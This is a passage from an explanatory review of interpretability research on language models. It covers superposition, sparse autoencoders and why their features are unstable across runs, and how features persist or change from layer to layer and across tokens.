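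Some of the disagreement comes from asking what makes a neuron fire, when it may be more useful to ask what the neuron contributes to the model's prediction. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron that adds "John" to a prediction in two unrelated contexts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Recalling a fact usually depended on many neurons, most of which represented something related to that fact. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that single neurons can steer a model about as well as trained methods, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained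 on labelled examples.

The evidence against neurons is stronger for older networks. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the principal components (the directions along which the network's activity varies most) gave more complete and more understandable explanations than the neurons did. This is compatible with Cammarata's view that older architectures made neurons messier. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* instead changes the training so that nearly all of a transformer's weights are zero, which makes its circuits much simpler.

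Much of the recent case for neurons, including the addition and community studies, comes from researchers at Goodfire. The work of Arora's group and of Shone and Dunlap is useful partly because they reached similar conclusions outside Goodfire. Together, these studies are good evidence that many neurons in current language models have a describable function when strongly active. They do not show that a single neuron is usually enough to represent something. For example, each addition neuron has a simple periodic response, but the sum depends on how several neurons combine.

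If some neurons do have two functions, each may belong to two ensembles, and its function at a given moment would depend on which other members are active. The community study could not test this properly, because each run of the Leiden algorithm assigns a neuron to only one group. A neuron that helped both to continue "an" and to close parentheses would be missing from one of the two groups. Pooling the six clusterings lets some groups share neurons, but the overlapping groups may be the same mechanism divided more or less finely.

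## Features as weighted ensembles

A neuron that helps both to continue "an" and to close parentheses may matter more for one task than for the other. A separate direction for each task can express this, because each direction gives the neuron its own weight, which may be large, small, zero or negative. Researchers usually scale the weights so that their squares add up to 1, so the ensemble {1, 2} among four nodes, weighted equally, becomes the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0).

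### Three features in two nodes

Two nodes have room for only two directions at right angles, but they can hold more than two features if the directions overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example with three features whose directions point 120 degrees apart:

- Feature 1: (1, 0)
- Feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)
- Feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

The nodes here can have negative values, like the numbers in a residual stream. Each active feature adds its direction, multiplied by its strength, to the state of the two nodes. Reading a feature back means multiplying each node's value by that feature's weight for the node, adding the two results, and replacing a negative sum with zero.

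| Strengths of features 1, 2, 3 | State of the two nodes | Weighted sums | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | (0.75, 0.43) | 0.75, 0, −0.75 | 0.75, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The readout recovers a single active feature exactly. When two are active, each weakens the readout of the other, which is called interference. In the third row, the weaker feature disappears from the readout, although it still affects the state. A decoder designed for at most two active features could recover both strengths, because only one combination would fit the state. When all three are equally active, they cancel out, and no decoder can distinguish this state from one with no active features. Superposition therefore works well only if features are sparse, meaning that few are active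 at once.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that training can produce such arrangements. They trained small networks to pass five features of unequal importance through two dimensions. When the features were often active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four of them as two opposite pairs, and at 90 per cent it stored all five in a pentagon. Larger networks have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues suggested that real networks behave like noisy versions of much larger, sparser ones, but said it was very unclear how far their toy results would generalise.

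There is now some evidence of superposition in real language models. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, analysed four families of open models and concluded that all four are in strong superposition, where a model represents all its features but their directions overlap. In their theory, the squared overlap between directions halves when the number of dimensions doubles, and the model's prediction error falls in the same way. The four families fitted this prediction. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. In a toy network the experimenter chooses the features, but in a language model researchers have to assume what the features are and then estimate their directions, so any count of features depends on both the assumption and the estimates.

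### Inside a sparse autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the most common way to estimate the directions. In a typical example, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) trained SAEs with 16,384 features on the residual stream of GPT-2, which has 768 numbers at each token. The SAE processes one state **h** at a time, in three steps.

First, the encoder computes a weighted sum of the 768 numbers for each feature and adds a constant:

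a = W_enc h + b_enc.

Next, a sparsity rule sets most of these 16,384 sums to zero. The TopK rule keeps only the *k* largest, here 64, and the result is the list of feature activations, **z**. An older rule sets negative sums to zero and, during training, adds an ℓ1 penalty, which is proportional to the total activation.

Finally, the decoder tries to rebuild the state from the features that are still active:

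ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, a list of 768 weights. The decoder multiplies each active feature's column by that feature's activation and adds the results.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α R(z),

where the first term is the squared error of the reconstruction and R(z) is the sparsity penalty, if there is one. GPT-2 itself does not change. Nothing in the loss refers to meaning, so researchers have to find out afterwards what makes each feature active.

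The three-feature example shows a weakness of this design. Suppose an SAE has learned the correct directions and also uses them as its encoder weights. Given the state (0.5, 0.87), which features 1 and 2 produced at full strength, it computes activations of 0.5 and 0.5 and rebuilds (0.25, 0.43), with a squared error of 0.25. Activations of 1 and 1 would give no error. Different encoder weights could correct this for one pair of features but not for all three pairs, because the encoder computes only one weighted sum per feature.

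The decoder column is the closest equivalent to an ensemble's list of members. The encoder weights determine when the feature is active, and the column determines how strongly each node takes part in the resulting pattern. A column such as (0.70, 0.70, 0.10, 0.10) has 98 per cent of its squared weight on two nodes, so treating those two as an ensemble is a reasonable approximation. A column of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) weights all four nodes equally, so no smaller group stands out. In the residual stream, even a concentrated column means little because, as Elhage and colleagues explain, one could rotate all the directions there, adjust the later weights to match, and have an identical model with different "members". Reading a column as a list of members makes good sense only for the activations of MLP neurons, where the activation function applies to each neuron separately.

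### Agreement between random starts

An SAE starts training with random weights. If the features are units that belong to the network, two SAEs with different starting weights should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on Pythia-160M, a small open language model. They trained two SAEs, each with about 33,000 features, on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Since the numbering of features is arbitrary, they paired the features of the two SAEs to maximize their average cosine similarity. They did this once with the encoder weights and once with the decoder columns, and counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

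By this standard, the two SAEs shared only 42 per cent of their features. Larger SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in any one run appeared in none of the others. The threshold is far above chance, because the best match for a random direction among 33,000 others in 768 dimensions would have a similarity of only about 0.15. But it is not especially strict, since a threshold of 0.7 allows two directions to be 45 degrees apart.

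Some of the unshared features were interpretable. One run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its written description predicted its activity well. The feature paired with it in the other run responded to letters inside longer words.

Whether this matters depends on which features fail to reappear. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and used a looser rule, counting a feature as reappearing in another SAE if any decoder column there had a similarity of at least 0.7. About 52 per cent of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in no more than 5 per cent. Unstable features were active less than half as often, and their descriptions more often mentioned fragments of words. Removing unstable features damaged GPT-2's predictions much less than removing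 stable ones, even when four times as many were removed to make up for their rarity.

They also repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, a check that the community study of Llama's neurons lacked. Few features were stable in this random network, but automatic descriptions of them could still score well. A high-scoring description is therefore only weak evidence that a feature belongs to the network, and agreement between runs is somewhat stronger.

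Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the features that seemed most important in GPT-2 were the least reproducible. They ranked features by how much removing each one worsened GPT-2's predictions. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no match in another training run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. The cause was a single direction that accounted for 97 per cent of the variation in GPT-2's activations, which each sparse autoencoder rebuilt from its own set of partly aligned features. This direction dominates because a few values in the residual stream are enormous. When Delisle and Tan removed it before training and added it back afterwards, agreement among the top 50 features rose from 4–39.5 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent in the affected models.

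This is consistent with the result that stable features matter more on average. The problem features make up only about 1 per cent of a dictionary (the full set of features an SAE has learned), so the random samples that Gerasimov's group removed would contain few of them. Delisle and Tan found a weak positive correlation between importance and reproducibility over whole dictionaries. After their correction, overall agreement was still between 44 and 68 per cent, so the dominant direction explains only part of the instability.

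Some of the remaining instability comes from the design of the SAE. In the comparison by Gerasimov and colleagues, SAEs with the older ℓ1 penalty had almost no unstable features, but they captured 83 per cent of the variation in GPT-2's activations, against 89 per cent for TopK. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the encoder with a procedure that searches for the best feature activations for each state separately, which avoids the kind of error in the three-feature example. On four small vision and language models, the average similarity between matched features in different runs was 0.84, compared with about 0.71 for six kinds of ordinary SAE. In tests on artificial data with known true features, methods whose runs agreed with each other also tended to recover those features.

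The amount of training data also affects which features an SAE learns, though the usual measures of quality can hide this. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens from the language model Gemma-2-2B. With 5 million tokens, the reconstructions preserved the model's predictions nearly as well, but only 2 per cent of the features strictly matched those from the larger run. With 50 million tokens, 29 per cent did. Two SAEs can therefore reconstruct a model's states almost equally well while dividing them into quite different features.

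*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) treats agreement between separate runs as a precondition for finding the network's true features, because runs that disagree cannot all have found them. Agreement does not prove they found them, since a method with a consistent bias would produce the same error in every run.

### Splitting and absorption

The features an SAE finds also depend on the size of its dictionary. In feature splitting, one feature in a small dictionary corresponds to several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Choi and colleagues applied their method to the image model CLIP. With about 3,000 features, it found one for golden retrievers. With about 12,000, it found six related ones, which responded to features such as fur, tails, muzzle shapes and puppies. Ordinary SAEs had nearly the same broad feature at both sizes. CLIP was the same throughout, so the number of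 retriever features depends on the dictionary size and the method.

Absorption is harder to notice. Paulo and Belrose describe an SAE with one feature for words that start with L and another for the token "lion". The general feature may not activate on "lion", even though the word starts with L. The sparsity rule encourages this. Suppose "starts with L" has the direction (1, 0), the rest of the meaning of "lion" has the direction (0, 1), and the network's state on "lion" is (1, 1). The SAE can rebuild this state with two features at strength 1, or with a single "lion" feature with direction (0.71, 0.71) and strength 1.41. The single feature takes one of the *k* available places instead of two, and the total activation is 1.41 instead of 2. The "lion" feature has then absorbed the information about the first letter, and someone who looked only at the general feature would wrongly conclude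 that the network had not represented the L.

A larger dictionary doesn't solve this. According to Shi and colleagues, a large comparison of SAEs found that increasing dictionary size from about 4,000 to 65,000 features improved reconstruction but worsened absorption for every design except one, which trains small dictionaries nested inside larger ones.

### Features that are active together

A researcher could group features by how often they are active together, as Shilov and colleagues grouped neurons that were influential together, but feature splitting makes the resulting groups hard to interpret. The sets of images that activated the six retriever features overlapped, with pairwise Jaccard similarities of 0.32 to 0.50. A clustering method might well put these features in one group, but that group would only reassemble a concept that the larger dictionary had divided.

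Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, avoided this problem by choosing their own features. They trained a small network on lists showing which of 10,000 common words appeared in each stretch of Wikipedia text. The network had to compress each list into a few hundred or a thousand numbers and then rebuild it. Each word was one feature, so the researchers knew every feature and how often any two were active together.

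Words that often occurred together had similar directions because interference between related features can help. With 200 dimensions, they formed clusters such as verbs, proper names and sports. Suppose the directions for "December" and "Christmas" have an overlap of 0.5. When both words are present, "December" adds 0.5 to the readout for "Christmas", which strengthens a correct answer. When only "December" is present, the same 0.5 would be an error, but a constant of −0.5 in the readout removes it. The months of the year also formed a circle because neighbouring months and seasonal words tend to appear in the same texts.

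This revises the 2022 account, in which interference was mostly noise that the network had to filter out. The clusters weakened with 800 dimensions but returned when training penalised large weights, as language model training commonly does. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) therefore distinguishes incidental sharing, where unrelated features share dimensions to save space, from structural sharing, where the overlap reflects a relation between the features. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) reports signs of structural sharing in real models, for a fairly small set of features that people had also rated.

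Overlap between groups can therefore carry information, as it does after association in the assembly calculus. These studies show that features that are active together can develop related directions, but they do not test whether a group of such features works as a unit.

### Causal effects

Removing a feature is an imperfect test of whether a network uses it. When Delisle and Tan removed one SAE feature from GPT-2, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by 17 per cent, but much of the damage from removing such features can come from the SAE itself.

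To see why, suppose the network's state is (1.2, 0) and the SAE rebuilds it from two features, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each at strength 1. Their second components cancel. Removing the first feature leaves (0.6, −0.8), so the second component is now −0.8 instead of 0. Delisle and Tan tested this explanation on the 50 most important features in each of four models. Removing only the part of each feature that lay outside the dominant direction reproduced 88 to 100 per cent of the average damage.

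Better evidence comes from edits that change an answer in a predictable way. In an experiment reviewed by Shi and colleagues, Gurnee and colleagues expressed a model's state for a concept as a combination of 16 directions plus a remainder. They derived each direction by measuring how changes in the model's activations affect the probability of a particular token. The 16 directions captured only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation, yet replacing that part with the corresponding part for another concept put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they replaced the remainder.

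A small set of directions can control what the model says about a concept, while most of the variation in the state has little effect on this task. The experimenters chose directions that affect output tokens, so the result is less surprising than it would be for SAE features. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with the decoder or encoder frozen at its random starting values, or with the decoder kept close to them. In a test of whether editing features could change one fact while preserving others, these SAEs scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. An edit can therefore succeed even if training has hardly changed the feature directions. However, in another test, on a specific grammatical task in GPT-2, a random decoder did markedly worse than a trained one.

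### Useful without being unique

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of a network's activations, not a complete list of the features that the network uses. This is a reasonable defence, because the same activations can be described accurately in more than one way. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can describe every state of two nodes, and so can (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). If the first pair represents scores in mathematics and reading, the second represents overall achievement and the difference between the two scores. Which pair is more useful depends on the question.

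Something similar may happen inside SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features from two runs, taken as groups, covered nearly the same subspace, meaning the set of states that a group of directions can produce. They then created artificial data with 80 ordinary features and 20 whose directions all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the ordinary features almost perfectly in every run, but a typical feature from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. In such cases the plane may be the stable unit, with each SAE learning different directions within it. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that this explains every unstable feature in a real model.

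The defence that SAEs are useful is limited by how well they compare with other tools. In comparisons that Shi and colleagues review, classifiers built on SAE features did worse on average than ordinary classifiers trained on the same activations, even when training data were scarce or contained errors. SAEs need no labels, so they have a clearer advantage when researchers don't know what to look for.

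### When the active features change

Chess is one of the few settings where a dictionary can be checked against known facts. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on a transformer that had learned from records of chess games, then measured how well single features identified properties of the board. These SAEs scored 0.48, compared with 0.11 for SAEs trained on the same transformer with random weights, so the features did reflect something the network had learned. But probes trained on labelled examples scored 0.98. An active feature can therefore be evidence that information is present, but an inactive feature is much weaker evidence that the information is absent.

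This matters for any study that follows features from one processing step to the next. Under a TopK rule that keeps 64 features, one with an activation of 0.51 may be kept while one with 0.50 is dropped. If the two values swap at the next token, one feature switches off and the other switches on, although the network's state has hardly changed. In the phrase "a lazy lion", the feature for words starting with L might be active on "lazy" but inactive on "lion" because of absorption. Over several images of the same retriever, activity might shift from the fur feature to the tail feature while the network represents a retriever throughout. Interference can also hide a feature that is still present, as in the third row of the table above.

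In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) obtained steadier features from the same models' activations by changing only how they trained the SAE, so the SAE evidently causes some of the flicker in features from ordinary SAEs. Before concluding that a network has dropped a representation, a researcher should measure the network's activations along the feature's direction at both steps, which avoids the SAE's sparsity rule. The researcher should also check whether SAEs trained from other random initializations show the same change.

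## Comparing representations from layer to layer

Each layer of a transformer has its own MLP neurons, so no neuron can stay active from one layer to the next. A direction in the residual stream can pass through layers unchanged, because each layer only adds its output to the stream.

### What a layer can do to a direction

The view of the residual stream as a shared channel between layers goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The state after layer i is

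r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i),

where a(i) is the output of the layer's attention part and m(i) is the output of its MLP. As *MoRFI* (2026) sets out, the attention output goes into the stream first, and the MLP then works on the sum. Both parts work on a rescaled copy of the state, while the stream itself keeps its original size.

The strength of a feature with direction d is the weighted sum d · r, so it changes from layer to layer as

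d · r(i) = d · r(i−1) + d · a(i) + d · m(i).

If a layer adds nothing along d, or if its two additions cancel, the feature's strength stays the same. The residual stream has no decay, so a feature lasts until some layer changes it, whereas in Druckmann and Chklovskii's model of the cortex, activity decays and other neurons have to restore what it represented.

Suppose the state is (2, 0) and the feature's direction is (1, 0), so the feature's strength is 2. A layer that adds (0, 3) leaves the strength at 2, although the cosine similarity between the old and new states is 0.55. A layer that adds (−2, 0) erases the feature. A layer that adds (−2, 2) moves the same value to the direction (0, 1), where a later layer can still read it if its weights match the new direction.

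*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a feed-forward part can erase a stored vector by detecting it and adding its negative, and that a parallel part can write a new value in its place. *An adversarial example for direct logit attribution* identifies parts of a four-layer transformer that remove what earlier parts wrote, which is some evidence that trained models also erase stored information. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues had suggested that models might do this to manage the limited room in the residual stream.

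A feature can also fade without being erased. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) found in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* that the average length of the state vector grows over the layers. If a feature keeps a strength of 2 while the state doubles in length, its share of the rescaled copy halves, and so does its direct influence on the next attention part or MLP.

*TIDE* (2026) gives a rough idea of how long information about a token's identity lasts across layers. It describes a modified transformer that adds information about the current token to the stream again at every layer. Leaving out the addition at layer 0 ruined the model's predictions, and leaving out the one at layer 1 raised perplexity by 8 to 13 per cent. In later layers, the additions mattered only at intervals. The paper interprets this to mean that token identity lasts for several layers and then needs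 refreshing. That is plausible, but it is inferred from the effects of leaving out additions, not from measurements of the token's direction at each layer.

### Matching features between layers

Researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer. The numbering of features in each SAE is arbitrary, so researchers then have to work out which feature in one layer corresponds to which in the next.

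Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, paired every feature in one layer of Gemma 2 with exactly one feature in another, choosing the pairing that made the SAE weights most similar overall. They then had a language model compare the written descriptions of the paired features. Almost none of the pairs had the same meaning in the earliest layers, but more did after layer 10. When they matched features from layers 10, 12 and 20 to those in later layers, the similarity in meaning declined gradually and remained substantial for about five layers.

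Matching failed in early layers partly because the SAEs had very different numbers of active features. The SAE for layer 2 had 141 active features per token on average, and the one for layer 3 had 59, so many of layer 2's active features could not have had an active partner in layer 3. Choosing SAEs with more similar numbers of active features improved the match.

Forcing features into pairs also hides where a new feature comes from. In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) instead worked backwards from each feature in Gemma 2 2B, looking for the most similar direction in the previous layer's residual stream, in the attention output and in the MLP output. If only the residual stream had a close match, the layer had probably carried the feature over. If only the attention or MLP output had a close match, the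 feature was probably new. If the residual stream and one of the outputs both had close matches, the layer had probably modified an existing feature. Some features had no close match in any of the three. The researchers also checked which matched features were active together on real text. Carried-over features became more common from about layer 16, and fewer new features came from the MLP after layer 18.

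Another test was to subtract a feature's matched predecessor from the model's state and see whether the feature switched off. Subtracting the most similar predecessor worked much better than subtracting one chosen at random from the five most similar. For carried-over features, this result follows partly from arithmetic. If the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.9, removing 2 units along the first removes 1.8 units along the second, unless the layer restores them. The test shows that the layer failed to rebuild the feature from other information, but not that the model uses the feature in the same way before and after the layer.

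Matching by direction also misses most of the cases where one feature helps produce another. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, studied the step from layer 7 to layer 8 in Pythia-160M. They looked for combinations in which a feature of the earlier state and a feature of the MLP's output together predicted a feature of the later state. They then removed the MLP feature and called the effect strong if the later feature changed by at least two of its standard deviations. In 88.0 per cent of the 38,125 combinations with strong effects, the later feature had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with each of the other two features.

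A feature that combines several contributions can be only moderately similar to each of them. For example, if the earlier state supplies (1, 0, 0), the attention part adds (0, 1, 0) and the MLP adds (0, 0, 1), the result is (1, 1, 1). Its cosine similarity to each contribution is only about 0.58, although all three were needed to produce it.

Droste and colleagues tested what the MLP adds, and a feature that the stream carries forward needs no addition, so the figure of 88 per cent does not mean that most features fail to persist. Combinations in which the MLP feature closely matched the later feature were more likely to have strong effects (70 per cent, compared with 14.5 per cent of all combinations). In a partial check on Gemma-3-4B, 53.6 per cent of the strong combinations lacked a close match, so the share varies between models.

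### Which features last longest

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study of this kind. It covers 3.9 million SAE features from six models and focuses on single-token features, which respond to one vocabulary item and its variants, such as "Manhattan" and "MANHATTAN". For GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B, it reports how many features had a match in the next layer with a cosine similarity of at least 0.3. It also compares the subspaces spanned by the 50 main directions of each layer's dictionary. Their alignment is 1 if the subspaces are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.

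| Step | GPT-2: features matched | GPT-2: alignment | Gemma-2-2B: features matched | Gemma-2-2B: alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 to 1 | 13% | 0.26 | 17% | 0.23 |
| Layer 1 to 2 | 84% | 0.95 | 48% | 0.36 |
| Later layers | 60–70% | 0.92 | over 95% | 0.51 |

In both models, the states change sharply after the first layer. In GPT-2, the alignment there is barely above the score of about 0.22 expected by chance for two random 50-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional stream. In later layers, Gemma has more individual matches, while GPT-2's main subspace changes less. The matching threshold, a similarity of 0.3, is generous because directions 73 degrees apart can meet it.

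These percentages need a baseline, because Paulo and Belrose found that many features differ even between two SAEs trained on the same layer. Training two SAEs on each layer would show how much of the mismatch between layers comes from the SAEs.

To measure persistence, Cho and colleagues compared each feature's similarity across layers with that of random pairs:

Z = (s − μ) / σ,

where s is the similarity, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation for random pairs. From layer 0 to layer 1 of GPT-2, single-token features had a mean score of 10.7 and features that respond to many different tokens had a mean of 4.0. These scores are hard to convert back into angles. For random directions in 768 dimensions, σ would be about 0.036, and even two identical directions would score only about 28. Some pairs in the study scored above 50, so its random pairs must have varied less than that.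 The scores are best used to rank features by persistence.

Cho and colleagues then asked whether features with similar directions also had similar meanings. They converted the written explanations of matched features into vectors and compared them. In GPT-2, pairs with a persistence score above 50 had a mean explanation similarity of 0.682, while the mean for pairs below 5 was 0.157. For Gemma-2-2B, the means were 0.61 and 0.32. Features with similar directions in neighbouring layers therefore tend to respond to similar text.

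Among the most persistent pairs, Cho and colleagues found mostly single-token features for names, such as "Cruz", "Matt" and "Scott", in layers 5 and 6 of GPT-2. By the study's strict criteria, however, each of those layers has only two single-token features, and 91 per cent of the model's single-token features are in layer 0. The name features must therefore be single-token in a looser sense. Paired name features are also likely to get similar explanations, because both explanations will mention the name. The result is good evidence that the stream preserves the identity of the current word, but weaker evidence that it preserves more abstract representations, such as the topic of a passage.

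The causal experiments in the same study tested single features, not matched pairs. Cho and colleagues removed a single-token feature from the stream and measured the change in the model's raw score for that token. Across seven combinations of model and SAE, the score fell significantly more than it did for control features in 178 of 208 layer tests. The typical effect was small, with a median change of −0.0024 in Gemma-2-2B with one widely used set of SAEs, compared with −0.00006 for the controls.

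The effect of removing a feature depended on its depth. In Gemma-2-2B, removing a feature in the last quarter of the layers lowered the token's score 13 to 30 times as much as removing one in the first quarter. Removing a feature in the first quarter disrupted later layers' intermediate predictions 7 to 16 times as much as removing one in the last quarter. Some of this second difference is unavoidable, because an early feature has many more layers after it. Still, the effects of early removals carried forward, as expected from the update formula. The study did not test whether removing a feature from layer 5 made its match in layer 6 disappear, so the causal results do not show that the two are one representation.

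In other kinds of transformer, features may last for only a few layers. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) studied models trained on gene activity in single cells. Only 2 to 3 per cent of features in any layer matched one in the next, and 98.2 per cent of the features in layer 0 lasted for at most three layers. Only 3.7 per cent of the longer-lasting features had a biological label, compared with 59.6 per cent of the short-lived ones. The paper concludes that the model rebuilds biological content at every layer.

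That study also grouped features into modules by how often they were active together, and found 6 to 12 modules in each of 18 layers. A module could persist while its features are replaced, much as an assembly can outlast its individual neurons. Matching whole modules between layers would test the ensemble idea more directly than matching individual features.

### One dictionary for many layers

Features don't need to be matched between layers if a single dictionary covers all of them. Lawson and colleagues trained a single SAE on the residual stream from all layers, treating each layer's state as a separate example, so that feature 500 had the same direction at every layer. They expected features to switch on at some layer and stay on at later ones, because the residual stream carries information forward by default.

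Over a sample of ten million tokens, most features were active at several layers, but on any one token a feature was usually active at a single layer. Lawson and colleagues measured this with the variance of the layer numbers at which a feature was active. Suppose a feature is active only at layer 3 on the word "dog" and only at layer 9 on the word "cat". If both words are equally common and activate it equally strongly, the variance over both words is 9, but the variance on each word is 0. If the feature were instead equally active at every layer from 3 to 9 on both words, the variance would be 4 on each word and over both words together. In the SAEs that Lawson and colleagues trained on Pythia models, a feature's variance on a single token was only about 1 to 10 per cent of its variance over all tokens.

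A researcher who looked only at the totals would therefore have concluded that features span many layers, when most appear at different layers on different occasions. Averaging over trials caused the same error in recordings of monkeys' working memory.

The SAE may still make the turnover look larger than it is, because it kept only the 32 strongest features at each layer. Lawson and colleagues also tested whether the turnover could be explained by the stream's coordinates drifting from layer to layer. They first translated each layer's state into the final layer's coordinates, using a transformation that other researchers had trained for this purpose. Activity on single tokens became somewhat more spread out across the layers, but the overall pattern remained.

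Crosscoders, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, allow for drift in a different way. A crosscoder takes in the states of all layers at once and computes a single list of feature activations:

z = S(ReLU(Σ_ℓ E_ℓᵀ x_ℓ + b)).

Here x_ℓ is the state at layer ℓ, E_ℓ holds the encoder weights for that layer, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and S keeps only the strongest features. A separate decoder then rebuilds each layer:

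x̂_ℓ = D_ℓ z + b_ℓ.

Each crosscoder feature has one activation across all layers but a separate direction in each, so it can follow a representation whose direction changes from layer to layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that crosscoders also learn one feature where separate SAEs would learn duplicates, which makes circuits much simpler.

However, a crosscoder cannot show a feature switching off halfway through the model, because the single activation applies to every layer. Researchers have instead looked at how strongly each feature contributes to rebuilding each layer. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, found that this measure is misleading. They trained crosscoders on eight layers each of four language models and calculated

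c = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S₈) / max(S₁, …, S₈),

where S_ℓ is the relative change in a feature's activation when the crosscoder receives zeros in place of layer ℓ. If blanking one layer changes the activation by 0.8, blanking each of four others changes it by 0.2, and the remaining three have no effect, then c is 1.6/0.8 = 2. In Pythia-410M, the average was about 2. The same formula applied to the size of the decoder weights gave more than 7, which made the features look as if they spanned almost every layer.

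Demou and colleagues then linked each feature's weights across layers and randomly blanked some layers during training. The average c roughly doubled. In Gemma-2-2B, the number of features that a language model classified as having a shared meaning rose from 405 to 3,319. Features that depended on many layers responded to categories such as US states or verbs of advocacy, while those that depended on one layer responded to digits, closing brackets or fragments of words.

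This result is compatible with the finding by Cho's group that the most persistent features mark single words, although the two appear to conflict. The value of c depends on which layers the crosscoder uses, not on which layers contain the information. If the stream carries the identity of a digit unchanged through all eight layers, the crosscoder can read it from any one of them without using the rest. That gives a c of 1, so a representation that persists through every layer can look confined to one. A high c may also mean that several layers each contribute part of the evidence for a concept, rather than that one representation persists through all of them. Random blanking further encourages the crosscoder to use more layers than it needs. Neither study gives the share of a model's representations that persist.

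### Similar directions and the same representation

*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) points out two weaknesses in comparing directions. The organisation of the stream may change over several layers, and the comparison ignores the data that pass through the model.

The first weakness can make a lasting representation look new. Suppose a layer rotates every state by 90 degrees, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x). It can do this by adding (−x − y, x − y) to the state. A feature in the direction (1, 0) now has the direction (0, 1), and the cosine similarity between the two directions is 0. The layer loses no information, because rotating the state back would recover both x and y.

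A comparison that allows for rotation has to fit a transformation between layers. *ReSAE* (2026) predicts a later state from an earlier one as

r(later) ≈ A r(earlier) + c,

and trains an SAE only on the part that this prediction misses. The matrix A can undo any rotation. But it can also be too generous, because it treats anything that is a weighted sum of earlier values as carried forward. If a layer adds a mathematics score to a reading score to get overall achievement, the prediction will be perfect, although no earlier layer may have used overall achievement for anything.

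A direction can also stay fixed from layer to layer while its function changes. In the months task that Feucht and colleagues studied, replacing the starting month in Llama's state mostly stopped changing the answer once the MLP in layer 18 had computed the sum. Even if the starting month stays in the residual stream in the same direction after that, it no longer has the same function.

Experiments that add a direction to the stream can also be interpreted in more than one way. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) found a feature in layer 28 of Gemma-2-9B that had close matches in neighbouring layers. Adding its direction to the stream at earlier layers influenced the model's behaviour about as strongly as adding it at layer 28. The earlier layers may use the direction in the same way as layer 28, or they may leave it unused while the stream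 carries it forward to layer 28. An experimenter could test this by adding the direction at layer 20, for example, and subtracting the same amount just before layer 28. Any remaining effect would have to come from how the layers in between processed it.

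## Measuring persistence from token to token

A transformer uses the same neurons at every token, so a researcher can count how many neurons in a layer are active at one token and also at the next. This overlap measures how similar two separate computations are, but showing that anything persisted from one to the other requires further evidence.

### Neurons and experts at successive tokens

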